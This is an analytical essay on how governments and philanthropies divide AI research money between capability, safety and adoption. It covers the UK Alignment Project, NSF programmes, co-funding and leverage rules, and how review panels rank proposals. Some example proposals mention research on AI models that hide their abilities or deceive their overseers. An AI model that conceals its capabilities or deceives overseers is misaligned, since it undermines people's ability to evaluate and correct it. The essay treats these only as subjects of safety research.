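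The UK AI Security Institute received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries for its alignment research funding, according to its *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. It shortlisted 101 and funded 60, or fewer than one in thirteen. Partway through the process, its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, wrote publicly that about 100 proposals were very promising and that the institute was £13 million to £17 million short. New partners, including OpenAI, Microsoft and the Australian government's AI Safety Institute, helped to add £12 million, bringing the total to £27 million. The institute does not seem to have said how many of the 41 rejected finalists it would have funded with more money.

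Irving's appeal is unusually useful for studying trade-offs because he estimated how much good work the budget would leave unfunded. If the funders of AI supercomputers or hospital software published similar estimates, a minister could at least compare the shortfalls.

When the government announced the awards in February 2026, it promised a second round, which the UK AI Security Institute expected to open that summer. By August, however, the institute had updated its *The Alignment Project* page to say that it was unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026, though it expected to offer other academic grants.

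By then, some of the people behind the fund had left the institute. *Import AI 461* (Clark, 2026) reported in June that members of its alignment team had left to start a non-profit called Sequent. Sequent is now called Resolution, and its co-founders include Alex Holness-Tofts, who had led strategy and operations for the Alignment Project, according to *Alex Holness-Tofts*, a profile on the website of MATS, a research training programme. It is unclear whether the departures caused the pause.

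Resolution has a $160 million grant from Coefficient Giving, of which $52 million depends on hiring and computing needs. The full grant is more than four times the size of the Alignment Project, whose £27 million is about $36 million at the exchange rate OpenAI used for its own contribution. The grant took six weeks from first conversation to confirmation, while the Alignment Project took almost seven months from launch to awards. This weakens the case that a public fund supporting the same kind of research pays for work that would not otherwise happen, and strengthens the case for funding work that Resolution and Coefficient Giving would not choose.

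The UK AI Security Institute also runs smaller schemes. According to its *Grants* page, the Challenge Fund offers up to £200,000 a project for work on misuse, cyber-attacks and similar problems, and asks for research that would not happen without the money. The Systemic Safety Grants, which the government announced at an AI summit in Seoul, went to 20 projects on protecting services such as transport, finance and health care from AI failures. Each grant was also limited to £200,000, so the programme cost at most £4 million.

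### Canada and Singapore

Canada's federal government announced C$50 million for AI safety in April 2024 and set up the Canadian AI Safety Institute later that year. The government divided the research between two organizations. The National Research Council, a federal laboratory network, works on government priorities such as cybersecurity. The Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR) received C$27 million for projects that researchers propose.

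In 2025 CIFAR awarded C$2.4 million to 12 projects (Davidson, 2026, *A Year of Impact for AI Safety in Canada*). Ten received C$100,000 each for one year, and two larger networks received C$700,000 each. One network studies AI bias against dialects, and the other studies how courts can protect themselves from AI-generated material. CIFAR then put C$1 million into four Canadian projects within the Alignment Project (Brooks, 2026, *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative*). The awards from both years add up to about an eighth of the C$27 million.

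In *Canadian AI Safety Institute aims to build community of researchers* (Lowey 2025), the programme's directors said they would start with known and emerging risks and leave aside the longer-term danger of AI much more intelligent than people. They also wanted safety and adoption to advance together. CIFAR justified the programme partly by saying that many Canadian businesses were not adopting AI because they lacked confidence in its safety. The British government made a similar argument for the Alignment Project. So sponsors can reserve money for safety research, excluding adoption projects, and still defend it as a way to increase adoption.

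Singapore reserved money by funding an institution. In 2022 two government agencies put S$50 million into a Digital Trust Centre at Nanyang Technological University, for research on subjects such as protecting privacy when organisations share data. In 2024 the government made the centre Singapore's AI Safety Institute. Because the money was committed before that change, counting the full S$50 million as AI safety funding would overstate what Singapore spends on it.

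### What the co-funders gained

Open Philanthropy recommended a $5 million grant to NSF for its Safe Learning-Enabled Systems program. If the donors gave nothing more, NSF's planned share was $15 million. The donors agreed only to observe the review, and NSF made the decisions. The donors could read proposals, panel summaries and anonymized reviews, and NSF would send them the projects' annual and final reports. NSF barred the donors' employees from taking part in any proposal.

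These rules guard against a donor steering money to a favoured team, but they do little about the larger influence a private organisation had by helping to persuade a public agency to reserve $20 million for one subject. How far that changed NSF's spending depends on what it would have funded otherwise. If it would have spent $5 million on such research anyway, the partnership raised the total by $15 million, and $10 million of that increase came from funding for other public research. NSF did not say which other research would have received the money.

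The Alignment Project gives its funders more say. Its rules let each coalition member score applications by its own criteria, and the members include Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services. OpenAI gave £5.6 million, about a fifth of the total. It says in *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* that it did not influence the selection, and that its money let the fund support more projects that had already been vetted. That seems plausible, because the institute had shortlisted its candidates months before OpenAI joined.

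At its launch, the fund's advisory board included Zico Kolter, a member of OpenAI's board, and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, according to Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project*. One of the 60 grants went to LawZero, a non-profit that Bengio founded. Expert reviewers and a moderation board assessed the proposals, so the grant doesn't show that Bengio took part in the decision. Still, the guidance for applicants has no rule on advisers' conflicts of interest, which are bound to arise in a field this small.

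### A third of the money

Every reserve so far is a fixed sum, but some scientists want a fixed share of research money. In October 2023 researchers from China, the West and elsewhere met at Ditchley Park in England and called on leading AI developers to spend at least a third of their AI research money on safety. They also asked governments to fund academic and non-profit work on AI safety and governance "in at least the same proportion", according to the Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023).

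The same month, Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2023) made a similar proposal in *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, which *Science* published in May 2024. They want large technology companies and public funders to give at least a third of their AI research budgets to safety and ethical use, which they describe as "comparable to their funding for AI capabilities". If safety gets a third, the two are comparable only if capability also gets about a third, because capability would get twice as much as safety if it took the other two-thirds. Their wording therefore fits best with the remaining third going to other things, such as adoption, though they do not say this.

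The scientists who proposed reserving a third of funding for safety research point to the size of the danger and the gap in effort. They cite estimates that only 1 to 3 per cent of AI publications are about safety, and argue that many safety problems will persist as models improve. These are good reasons to spend more, but they don't show why the share should be a third rather than a tenth or a half. Later statements from the same series of meetings dropped the number. In IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024), the scientists asked for new funds that would grow to "a significant fraction" of world spending on AI research. In Shanghai in 2025, they called for red lines and research on AI that is safe by design, according to *Special Edition*, a newsletter issue on that year's World AI Conference.

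No public funder seems to have adopted the one-third rule. The nearest precedent comes from a private company and is discouraging, since OpenAI later disbanded the team it had promised computing power to.

Economists have tried to calculate how much to spend on reducing AI risk. Charles Jones of Stanford University starts from the roughly $10 million that US agencies use as the value of a life when they judge safety rules. On that basis, removing a 1 per cent risk of death is worth about $100,000 to each person, more than a year of American output per head. Jones finds that spending at least 1 per cent of GDP a year on reducing AI risk could be justified, even for people who care nothing about future generations. For the United States that is roughly $300 billion a year, compared with the $20 million over two years that NSF reserved. The result depends heavily on an explicit assumption about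 how much risk each dollar removes, which nobody has measured.

A fixed share also affects when safety research gets its money. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), an economic model of a laboratory during a period of rapid AI progress, compares ways to find computing power for safety. Taking it from customers early in the period works almost as well as the best tested rule that also allows cuts to research, with a gap of less than one percentage point. The model assumes that the danger ends with that period, and it describes a laboratory rather than a ministry. But if early safety research is worth more, a fixed share of a growing budget provides the least money when it is most valuable. Times Higher Education reports that UKRI's strategic AI budget will rise from £143 million in 2026–27 to £397 million in 2029–30. A third of that would be about £48 million in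 the first year and £132 million in the last.

### How to count it

Applying a one-third rule requires knowing how much a funder spends on AI in total. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, has tried to measure this for public research. *Measuring the AI content of government‑funded R&D projects* describes a list of key terms that OECD researchers used to find AI projects in 13 funding databases from eight countries and the EU. The method could produce a comparable total for each funder, though it will miss projects that describe AI in unusual words and include some that only mention it in passing.

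In Britain, the size of a one-third target for safety research would depend on which budget it applied to. A third of UKRI's £1,584 million for AI over four years would be £528 million, while a third of the strategic line alone would be £378 million. If the government counted the AI Security Institute's budget as safety spending, it might meet much of either target without UKRI funding any new projects.

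The numerator is harder to settle because some grants, like Yao's, serve several goals. A funder with 100 AI grants of equal size might have ten that are purely about safety, 30 that combine safety with capability, and 60 that have nothing to do with safety. Safety gets 40 per cent if the funder counts every mixed grant in full, which meets a one-third rule, but only 25 per cent if it counts half of each, which does not. A binding rule would give officials a strong reason to choose the generous method, so anyone who proposes the rule should also propose a counting method. Bengio, Hinton and colleagues did not, and their list of safety topics is broad enough to include robustness, bias and defences against cyber-attacks.

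### Safety as somebody else's job

Once a funder has a safety programme, the officials who run its other programmes may feel free to ignore safety. There are some signs of this in Britain, where UKRI is a member of the coalition behind the Alignment Project but its own AI strategy barely covers control of the most capable models. The White House dropped such research from its priorities while AI Forge carried on. There is no evidence in either case that the reserved funding caused the omission, and officials might well have left safety out anyway.

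Yao's interpretability grant is an American counterexample. It came through one of NSF's ordinary schemes for early-career researchers, after Safe Learning-Enabled Systems had stopped taking applications. A funder worried about the problem can treat the reserved money as a minimum and also ask applicants to its general AI programmes a few of the questions NSF asked in the reserved one, such as what safety means for their system.

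Reserved programmes are easy to close. NSF archived one and Britain's AI Security Institute has paused another, each after a single call. But outsiders can name both programmes and the sums involved, and can ask what replaced them. If NSF had spread the same $20 million across its general AI grants and later stopped, probably nobody outside the agency would have noticed.

### Relabelled work and new researchers

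Reserved money also gives researchers a reason to describe existing work as safety research. NSF anticipated this and excluded proposals that would improve safety mainly as a side effect of better performance on standard measures, such as accuracy. The rule is close to the test for capabilities externalities, an idea that few public funders have written into a call. But a strict boundary also keeps out useful work. NSF excluded research on defending AI systems against attackers, which is now one of AI Forge's three subjects.

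The Alignment Project has no such rule. None of its five criteria concerns whether a project would make AI more capable, and at least one project it funds might do so. Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli of Stanford University are testing a new way to train models whose results should be easier to predict. The institute says they will also examine whether a change to a model's design can "speed up convergence and improve performance". The work is relevant to safety, since predictable training could clearly help people steer a model, but safety money may also pay for a capability gain, and nobody appears to have weighed one against the other.

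It is unclear how often researchers relabel their work as safety research. The incentive is probably weaker than it looks, because fewer than 8 per cent of applicants to the Alignment Project won a grant, and a researcher with a good capability project would often have had better odds in an ordinary competition. Relabelling should be most tempting where the reserve is large and few people apply. A sudden one-third rule would create those conditions, because a funder that went from a few per cent to a third in one year would need many more safety proposals than the field could write, and researchers outside it would submit the rest.

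One purpose of a reserve is to attract people who have never worked on safety. The best evidence that it can do so comes from the Alignment Project, whose 60 projects also draw on cognitive science and pure mathematics. Its winners include the physicist Silverstein and the economists Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT, who study how rules and information shape behaviour and will apply this to AI systems. The evidence from Canada is more mixed. Each of CIFAR's first ten grants can pay for up to two postdoctoral researchers, according to Brooks (2025), in *CIFAR announces first AI safety Catalyst Grants under new national program*. But two of the four Canadian winners in the Alignment Project, Linglong Kong and Bei Jiang, already held CIFAR chairs in AI, according to their research institute, Amii (2026).

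A list of winners doesn't show what they would have done without the money. Some may have been moving towards alignment anyway, since the subject had become much more prominent by 2025. The institute could find out fairly cheaply by checking in 2028 how many of the 60 winning finalists and the 41 losing ones were still working on alignment. All of them passed the same first stage and most probably had similar ambitions, so the comparison would give a reasonable estimate of how many researchers the £27 million had attracted, though the winners presumably had stronger proposals on average.

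## Adoption targets, co-funding and impact criteria

Funders can exclude adoption projects by reserving a call for safety research. They can also favor adoption, less visibly, by changing the terms of an open competition to help proposals close to practical use. They can require a company or another user to pay part of the cost, score a proposal's likely impact alongside its scientific merit, or judge projects against a target for uptake or productivity.

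Governments also fund adoption directly. In June, Computer Weekly's *UK government pumps £200m into AI skills and adoption* (2026) reported a £200 million scheme to help British businesses learn, adopt and scale AI. But when funders build adoption into the rules of a research competition, it is harder to see how much this detracts from the other goals.

### What a co-funding rule does to a competition

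A co-funding rule affects which proposals researchers write. Suppose a funder wants an outside partner to pay 30 per cent of a project's cost, and a computer scientist has ideas for a tool that drafts discharge letters for hospitals and a method for finding mistakes that many medical AI systems share. A software supplier may well pay towards the tool, because it can sell the result. No single company has much reason to pay for the method, because the benefit would be small for each hospital and shared with the company's competitors. She therefore proposes the tool, and the reviewers never see the method, however carefully they weigh safety against usefulness.

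Rules about who must take part have a similar effect. For UKRI's *Collaborative AI solutions to improve productivity in key sectors*, an earlier competition worth up to £32 million, a British business had to lead each project. The team also had to include a smaller firm, a large firm, and a university or research organisation. University researchers could not lead a project, even if the idea was theirs.

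Some competitions also set the share of project costs that each type of partner must account for. Innovate UK Business Connect's *Frontier AI Discovery* describes a competition whose second-phase projects cost between £5 million and £10 million. Large organisations must account for 30 to 40 per cent of the costs, smaller firms for more than 30 per cent and academics for 20 to 30 per cent. Innovate UK Business Connect warns that applicants' chance of success could be about 2 per cent, so a team may spend months assembling partners and receive no funding.

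Innovate UK, the part of UKRI that funds businesses, usually covers up to 70 per cent of a small firm's costs in industrial research, up to half of a large firm's, and all of a university's eligible costs. In a £10 million project where large firms spend £3.5 million, small firms £4 million and a university £2.5 million, the public would pay £1.75 million + £2.8 million + £2.5 million = £7.05 million at those maximum rates, and the companies would pay £2.95 million. The ratio of private to public money, which officials call leverage, would be about 0.4 to 1.

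UKRI looks for leverage even when it funds work that companies avoid. Universities bidding for its *Fundamental AI Research Lab (Grant)* need evidence that they can secure partnership or leverage from industry. This requirement applies to the university rather than to each project, and UKRI may reasonably want the laboratory to outlast its grant. But the requirement gives an advantage to universities that companies already like working with.

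In UKRI's *Transformative sustainable AI technologies (Grant)*, a £10 million call that closed in November 2026, reviewers must ignore any extra money from the applicants' own universities when scoring proposals, presumably because rich universities could otherwise buy a better ranking. Outside partners may still contribute cash, equipment or staff, and applicants list the value of each contribution, so this support can count in a proposal's favour.

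### Three private dollars for each federal one

In their research memo for fiscal year 2028, Kratsios and Vought tell agencies to give priority to projects with a meaningful contribution from industry, philanthropy, states or foreign partners. They argue that these contributions spread risk, speed up the move from research to use and show that a market exists. Agencies must do this "within existing resources", so projects with partners will displace some projects without them.

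The argument has some force, because a hospital that spends its own money on a tool has probably checked whether its staff would use it, while one that only writes a letter of support may not have. Co-funding can also bring in a partner's data and expertise. But Kratsios and Vought also want agencies to shift towards foundational research, because its benefits are spread widely and are hard for a company to capture. Co-funding is hardest to find for those projects. They recognise this problem in manufacturing, where they expect partners to share the cost of later-stage work more often than that of early science, but they give no equivalent advice for AI.

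For prizes, they set a minimum of three private dollars for each federal dollar. They also suggest adding faster regulatory approval, access to federal test facilities or a promise to buy the winning product. Test facilities could help a team find out whether its system is safe, but faster approval could leave regulators less time to check.

A prize can reach high leverage because the losers also spend money. If the government offers $10 million and 20 teams each spend $1.5 million trying to win it, the leverage is 3 to 1, although 19 teams get nothing. The $10 million Ansari X Prize, which a private foundation offered for a reusable crewed spacecraft and awarded in 2004, drew about $100 million of spending. Some of the losing teams' work was probably useful and some of it duplicated the winner's.

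Leverage also says little about additionality. Let L be the private money per public dollar, and a the share of that private money which companies would have spent on the same work anyway. If the public dollar itself pays for new work, the total new work per public dollar is

1 + L × (1 − a).

A project with 3 to 1 leverage, in which companies would have spent 90 per cent of their share anyway, adds 1 + 3 × 0.1 = $1.30 of spending per public dollar. A project with 0.5 to 1 leverage, whose partner would otherwise have spent nothing, adds $1.50. An official who ranks projects by leverage would choose the first, even though it adds less. This mistake is likely to be common, because companies contribute most readily to work they already wanted to do.

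A target of three private dollars per federal dollar would be very hard to meet for safety research. Donors to NSF's Safe Learning-Enabled Systems programme contributed $5 million alongside a planned $15 million from NSF, which is 33 cents per federal dollar, or a ninth of the prize target. The target would not have applied to that programme, which awarded grants. But an agency that moves money from grants to prizes will find it easier to attract private money for a cheaper chip than for a way to detect deception in AI models.

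### Scoring impact alongside merit

Scoring impact does not require a co-funder. Applicants only have to persuade reviewers that the work will be useful, so a method for finding mistakes that medical AI systems share, for example, has a better chance of being funded than it would under a co-funding rule. Researchers respond by choosing topics with a clear user and by adding a paragraph or a partner to the proposal to show how the work will be used.

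In its sustainable-AI call, UKRI assesses impact as part of an area called "vision and approach". Reviewers consider whether the work is excellent, timely and likely to add to knowledge, and how it would affect research, society, the economy or the environment. Because they assess these together, the public cannot tell how much of a high mark is due to the science and how much to its likely use.

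Applicants must also explain how success could serve the government's AI Opportunities Action Plan and Industrial Strategy. A team that wants to cut the cost of running AI can do this easily, but one whose experiments might show that a popular kind of system should not be deployed would struggle to present that as a contribution to growth, even though it could save the country an expensive mistake. UKRI eases the requirement by accepting long-term and speculative rewards and by not expecting new models or companies within two years.

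The European Commission states its weighting more openly. In January 2024 it launched GenAI4EU, an initiative to get European industries and public services to use generative AI, as part of an AI innovation package. The European Research Executive Agency's *Research and Artificial Intelligence* lists that package among the milestones of EU policy. The Commission has put the initiative's total funding at close to €700 million across several EU programmes. One GenAI4EU call under Horizon Europe, the EU's main research programme, was titled *End user-driven application of Generative Artificial Intelligence models in healthcare*.

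Horizon Europe reviewers normally give up to five points each for excellence, impact and the quality of the plan. A proposal needs at least three points on each criterion and ten in total. In a "research and innovation action", the Commission pays all eligible costs and the three scores count equally. If officials choose an "innovation action" instead, which is closer to the market, the Commission pays companies only 70 per cent of their eligible costs, so they need co-funding for the rest. It also multiplies the impact score by 1.5 when it ranks proposals.

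The table shows two invented proposals under both rules.

| Proposal | Excellence | Impact | Plan | Equal weights | Impact × 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New method for finding errors in medical AI | 5 | 3.5 | 4 | 12.5 | 14.25 |
| Use of an existing AI system in 30 hospitals | 4 | 4.5 | 4 | 12.5 | 14.75 |

The proposals tie when the criteria have equal weights, but the hospital project wins in an innovation action, where the Commission counts one point of impact as one and a half points of excellence. Few funders state how much usefulness is worth relative to scientific quality. The Commission doesn't score safety separately, so applicants have to present it as part of another criterion.

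Some criteria favour people who already use AI. In Britain, *AIRR compute opportunity AI for science* offered scientists time on the AI Research Resource, the government's network of AI supercomputers. Reviewers assessed four things, including ethical or responsible research and whether applicants had already used the specialised chips on which AI runs. Favouring experienced applicants reduces the risk of wasting scarce computing time, but it puts scientists who have yet to start using AI at a disadvantage, and they are the people an adoption policy most needs to reach.

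### UKRI's call for AI adoption in science

On 29 September 2026 UKRI opened "Enabling AI adoption across science and engineering", a £5 million call that closed on 1 December. It invited exploratory projects that combine AI expertise with expertise in another field. A project could cost up to £250,000, with UKRI paying 80 per cent, up to £200,000, and the university paying the rest. If the £5 million is UKRI's own contribution, it will pay for 25 projects of the maximum size.

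Only organisations eligible for UKRI grants, mostly universities and research institutes, could apply. The 20 per cent contribution is a weak test of demand because universities pay that share on most UKRI grants, whether or not anyone wants the result. UKRI relied on reviewers to judge whether a proposed use of AI was worthwhile, so a project could win funding without company backing.

Every project must start on 26 April 2027 and finish within a year. That probably suits teams that already have their data and want to apply an existing model to it. It is much less suitable for studying how a model's errors build up, because a laboratory may have to use a model for several years before anyone notices that it has been misdirecting experiments.

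UKRI does not mention safety in its summary of the call, but it routinely asks applicants about ethics and responsible research. In its sustainable-AI call, for example, it required applicants to identify the wider effects of their work and explain how they would reduce unintended harm, including misuse and accidents. Teams that saw no ethical issues could explain why. NSF had asked for much more in its reserved safety programme.

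The adoption call is part of UKRI's IS8 AI Programme, named after the eight sectors of the government's Industrial Strategy. The programme is also putting up to £10 million into explainable AI and up to £10 million into sustainable AI. The sustainable AI work is largely about making systems cheaper to run, so it counts mostly as capability research. Together with the adoption call's £5 million, these sums come unusually close to a direct comparison of funding for the three goals, but UKRI announced them in separate calls and did not explain the ratio.

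EPSRC used eligibility rules to encourage adoption in a larger scheme, the Turing AI Pioneer Interdisciplinary Fellowships, which could cost up to £2,187,500 each. It barred people with a background in core AI research, according to C2D3's *Restricted call EPSRC Turing AI Pioneer Interdisciplinary Fellowships outline*. Fellows come from other sciences and learn to use AI, preferably alongside a specialist. Without the ban, AI researchers who had become interested in biology, for example, could have competed with biologists and might have won many of the places.

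### The AI Efficiency Challenge

The AI Efficiency Challenge, which offers up to $21 million over two years, is the clearest American example of funding based on deployment. NSF supports it through STRIDE Ventures, a joint venture with the innovation company Start2 Group. Awards are capped at either $3.5 million or $1.75 million, so the full $21 million would cover six maximum awards of the larger size or twelve of the smaller.

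The organisers want technology that is almost ready to use. According to STRIDE Ventures' *Info Session*, they pair "Pitchers", who have a way to make AI more efficient, with "Catchers", who run AI on a large scale and can install it. Each team that proposes to install such technology needs a letter of intent from a Catcher, according to FindMyMoney.App's *NSF AI Efficiency Challenge (STRIDE Ventures) 2026*, a private grants guide. A university team with a good algorithm but no large data centre therefore has to find a partner before it can compete. A limited number of other teams develop ways to measure efficiency and apply under different requirements.

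The work then runs in three stages. At the end of a stage, the organisers make a go or no-go decision and continue funding only projects that show measurable impact. This protects public money better than a single decision at the start. If a $3.5 million project fails after spending $500,000, NSF can save the other $3 million. The teams also know in advance what the organisers will measure, and will concentrate on it.

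Although the challenge is run like an adoption scheme, much of it fits the definition of capability research. NSF wants to cut the cost of training and running AI, relieve the shortage of data-centre capacity and bring new models to market sooner. With cheaper computing, a company can serve more customers with the same model, but it can also train a larger one.

Efficiency is easy to measure, for example as the cost of answering a thousand questions, but some side effects of improving it are harder to measure. Developers can make a model cheaper to run by pruning it, or removing some of its parameters. Hong, Duan and colleagues (2024) found in *Decoding Compressed Trust* that pruning could significantly worsen a model's results on tests of trustworthiness, while storing its parameters with moderately less precision largely preserved those results. Teams that reported only cost and accuracy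 would miss the difference. NSF does not mention safety in its announcement, so any check of this kind depends on the teams, their Catchers or the organisers.

Applicants may also have a reason to accept less money. In an earlier STRIDE challenge, the organisers set no cap on overheads or fees but told applicants they would look favourably on lower rates (Start2 Group, *Info Webinar #3*, 2026). Someone still has to pay for buildings and accounting, so a low rate is often a hidden form of co-funding.

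### What funders count

BridgeAI is Innovate UK's programme for getting AI into sectors that have been slow to use it. In its first three years it supported more than 5,000 organisations and helped to implement more than 820 AI projects, or about one for every six organisations, according to Innovate UK Business Connect's *BridgeAI Report* (2026). These figures are useful measures of activity, but they don't cover how many projects were still running a year later, what they saved, or how many would have gone ahead without help. One BridgeAI competition, the *BridgeAI Supply Chain Demonstrator*, offered up to £2 million for projects intended to raise productivity within firms, which is a better aim but much harder to measure.

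Whether an AI tool is judged a success can depend on what evaluators measure. Suppose a tool doubles the amount of code that a firm's programmers write, but the firm releases only a fifth more software and its customers download no more than before. An evaluator who counted code would report a large success, one who counted releases a moderate success, and one who counted downloads might find little benefit to users.

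Releases are also an imperfect measure. Programmers may use the extra code to repair old software without producing a new release. Companies may take years to reorganise their work around a new tool, so early measurements could underestimate the eventual gain. Still, a funder with an adoption target should measure outcomes as close to the user as its budget allows. A gap between code and releases would also give the funder reason to ask what is holding releases back. If the obstacle is reviewing and testing, adoption money may be best spent on better tests.

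Adoption is hard to count partly because much of it happens outside AI programmes. *One Bad NOFO?* (2025) analyses more than 40,000 non-defence federal grant notices posted between 2009 and 2024. Agencies promoted AI in ordinary notices, and grant winners used it for routine work under grants meant for other purposes. Agencies could steer this use through a grant's objectives, selection criteria and restrictions. A count of only the programmes with AI in the title therefore misses some of the spending and some of the rules.

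RAND Europe will run Britain's first national survey of AI in research, according to its *AI in research*. The survey will ask how researchers use AI, what helps or hinders them, and how policy could support responsible and effective use. Repeated surveys should show whether use is spreading, which would help an evaluator judge whether UKRI achieves the productivity gains it hopes for by 2031. But they will not show by themselves whether a particular grant caused the spread.

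A funder could estimate how much adoption its grants caused by comparing winners with applicants who only just missed. Kratsios and Vought want agencies to build data systems that follow both groups over time. If 70 per cent of winning hospitals and 60 per cent of the near-misses use an AI tool three years later, the funder can credit the programme with roughly ten percentage points, not 70.

Safety results are hard to fit into such counts because careful testing can make a project look worse. If one hospital checks its AI tool closely and reports 12 serious errors, while another checks nothing and reports none, a funder that rewards low incident counts will reward the second. The funder would do better to ask how many cases each hospital checked and how quickly it fixed the errors it found.

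### Testing paid for by adoption money

Adoption funding can also pay for safety work, sometimes with good reason. A hospital will not use a system it distrusts, so testing the system may increase use more than a subsidy would. UKRI makes a version of this argument in its explainable-AI call, which has twice the budget of its call on adoption in science. The explainability projects are fundamental research, though, so the call shows that a funder can justify safety-related work by its benefit to adoption, but not that anyone will test a system now in use.

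A more direct example is the £11 million AI Assurance Innovation Fund, which DSIT announced in September 2025. Assurance firms test and check AI systems for the organisations that buy or sell them. The fund is meant to improve their methods, as part of a plan to build a British assurance market and increase trust in AI. Its purpose is largely economic, but the tests could still find dangerous faults. Customers will mostly buy tests for failures that would cost them money, so the market is likely to neglect harms to other people.

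Funders can also make payments depend partly on safety. Next Frontier AI, a competition to build new AI laboratories, will start with up to ten teams and finish with up to three. At each stage, the jury considers safety and evaluations along with research plans, infrastructure and early user trials, according to Next Frontier AI. A team that neglects safety could lose its next payment, so it has a stronger incentive to take safety seriously than if it only had to answer a safety question on its application. The jury could still advance a team with a weak safety record if its trials went well.

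NSF could do something similar in the AI Efficiency Challenge without a new programme. STRIDE Ventures has invited specialists in benchmarking to help measure efficiency. These specialists could run the same safety tests on each model before and after a team makes it cheaper, and the organisers could limit how much worse the results may get. Each team would then have to show how its changes affected safety before it received the next stage of funding.

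## Expert panels and peer review

Once a funder has fixed the budget, the subject and the rules, it usually leaves the choice of projects to experts. Most research councils use peer review, in which other researchers judge each proposal, and an expert panel, which scores and ranks the proposals. These experts often know more about the research than anyone else in the process, but they compare proposals with one another, and funders don't ask them how much of the money should go to capability, safety or adoption.

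### From the written reviews to the funding line

A researcher who wants to detect when AI models hide what they can do might send a proposal to EPSRC. Officials check that it is complete and within the council's remit, then send it to several specialists. Each reviews the proposal and scores it, usually from one to six. The researcher reads the anonymous reviews and can reply.

A panel then meets to rank the proposal against perhaps thirty others. Two or three members introduce each proposal, and most of the others will not have read it closely. The panel weighs the reviews and the applicant's reply rather than reviewing the proposal again. Officials then fund proposals in ranked order until the money runs out, and the point where they stop is the funding line.

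Officials make the final decisions. At NSF, a programme officer can recommend a proposal over one that the panel ranked higher, though a senior official normally has to agree. An officer could use this power to correct the balance between capability, safety and adoption, but has no duty to. CRANE (2026), a call for proposals from an EPSRC-funded British cybersecurity network, tells its award panel to consider "topic balance across the portfolio". But CRANE's topics are subjects such as secure robots, so a panel could balance them while funding only one of the three goals.

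The European Research Council (ERC), which funds researchers' own ideas across the EU, reviews each proposal in two steps. According to Palacký University Olomouc's *Changes to the ERC work programmes for 2026 and 2027*, reviewers at the first step read only a short part of the proposal, the applicant's CV and a summary of results. They do not assess feasibility until the second step, when they also consider resources and time. This should help researchers with an important question and an unproven method, including many AI safety researchers, because reviewers cannot reject them for the method before reading it in full.

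Disagreement between reviewers can affect which proposals get funded, even if nobody intends it to. The table shows four invented proposals, each with four reviews, competing for two grants. The spread is the standard deviation of each proposal's scores.

| Proposal | Goal | Scores | Average | Spread | Panel's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI that reads hospital scans | Adoption | 6, 5, 5, 5 | 5.25 | 0.50 | 5.15 |
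| Cheaper way to train models | Capability | 5, 5, 5, 5 | 5.00 | 0.00 | 5.00 |
| Detecting hidden abilities in models | Safety | 6, 6, 6, 3 | 5.25 | 1.50 | 4.95 |
| New method for combining models | Capability | 5, 5, 4, 4 | 4.50 | 0.58 | 4.38 |

On averages alone, the safety and adoption proposals would win. But the reviewer who gave the safety proposal a 3 has written a page of objections that the panel has to discuss, while nobody has said anything against the cheaper way to train models. Panel members may then play safe. If they in effect deduct a fifth of a point for every point of spread, the panel's score is

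average − 0.2 × spread,

and the safety proposal drops to third place, 0.05 points short of a grant. Any deduction of more than a sixth of a point would have had the same result. The panel has chosen capability over safety, although no member argued that capability mattered more.

The panel's caution makes sense if the lowest score came from the one reviewer who noticed a fatal flaw, but less sense if the reviewers disagree about whether the idea will work and success would be worth a great deal. For example, a project that deserves a 6 might be worth 20 units of benefit, one that deserves a 5 worth 8, and one that deserves a 3 worth 1. If each reviewer is equally likely to be right, the safety proposal is then worth 15.25 units on average and the cheaper training method 8. The same calculation would favour a capability proposal that divided its reviewers. Safety proposals may divide reviewers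 more often than others do, but nobody seems to have measured this.

Small differences in score matter most when money is short. DevelopmentAid's *Horizon Europe (2021–2027)*, a funding website's copy of EU results, covers a call on explainable and robust AI. Reviewers judged 92 proposals good enough to fund, with requests totalling €673 million, and the European Commission funded three. The funding line was 15 points out of 15, so a proposal that lost half a point on one criterion went unfunded. Fourteen proposals had scored at least 14. A proposal that divides its reviewers has almost no chance in such a competition, since the experts must agree on one score and one doubtful reviewer can prevent full marks. The reviewers also had no further way to show that good safety research was going unfunded, and they could not take money from another call, however strong the proposals were.

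### Who applies, who judges and who competes with whom

Christoph Trattner and Emily LaRosa of the University of Bergen describe a related problem in *AI exposes what grant review really measures* (2026). One researcher wants to study how AI news systems serve a language with few speakers, for which no dataset exists. Another wants to study a popular English-language system and already has data and early results. A panel can reasonably call the second project more feasible. But if panels keep choosing projects on that basis, the first language will remain poorly studied because it was poorly studied before.

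Much AI safety research lacks the standard tests that let a team working on image recognition, for example, show a graph of its progress. A team that wants to find out whether a model would deceive its overseers may have to spend a year working out how to measure that. Trattner and LaRosa propose small preparation grants for worthwhile questions that cannot yet produce a competitive application, judged by how much uncertainty they resolve. They also expect the problem to get worse, because AI now helps everyone write a polished proposal, and panels may respond by relying more on preliminary data and track records. That would be especially hard on physicists or economists who want to move into safety research.

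The balance between the goals therefore depends largely on who applies, who sits on the panel and which proposals the panel compares. The ERC determines which proposals are compared when it divides research into fields. According to the ERC's *Panel members*, it has 28 panels in three domains. A single panel, PE6, covers computer science, and its members for Advanced Grants have included the cryptographer Ivan Damgård and the AI researcher Luc De Raedt. The ERC publishes the names after each competition, so outsiders can check which fields the judges came from. AI Forge, by contrast, does not name the members of its governing council.

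In September 2026 the ERC announced that it would create a panel on the fundamentals of AI. Its stated reason is that AI has grown quickly and now accounts for a significant share of the proposals sent to the existing PE6 panel. That justifies splitting a crowded panel but doesn't show which kind of AI research the ERC thinks Europe needs more of. The new panel's name suggests that it will cover how AI systems learn and reason, not their use in other sciences.

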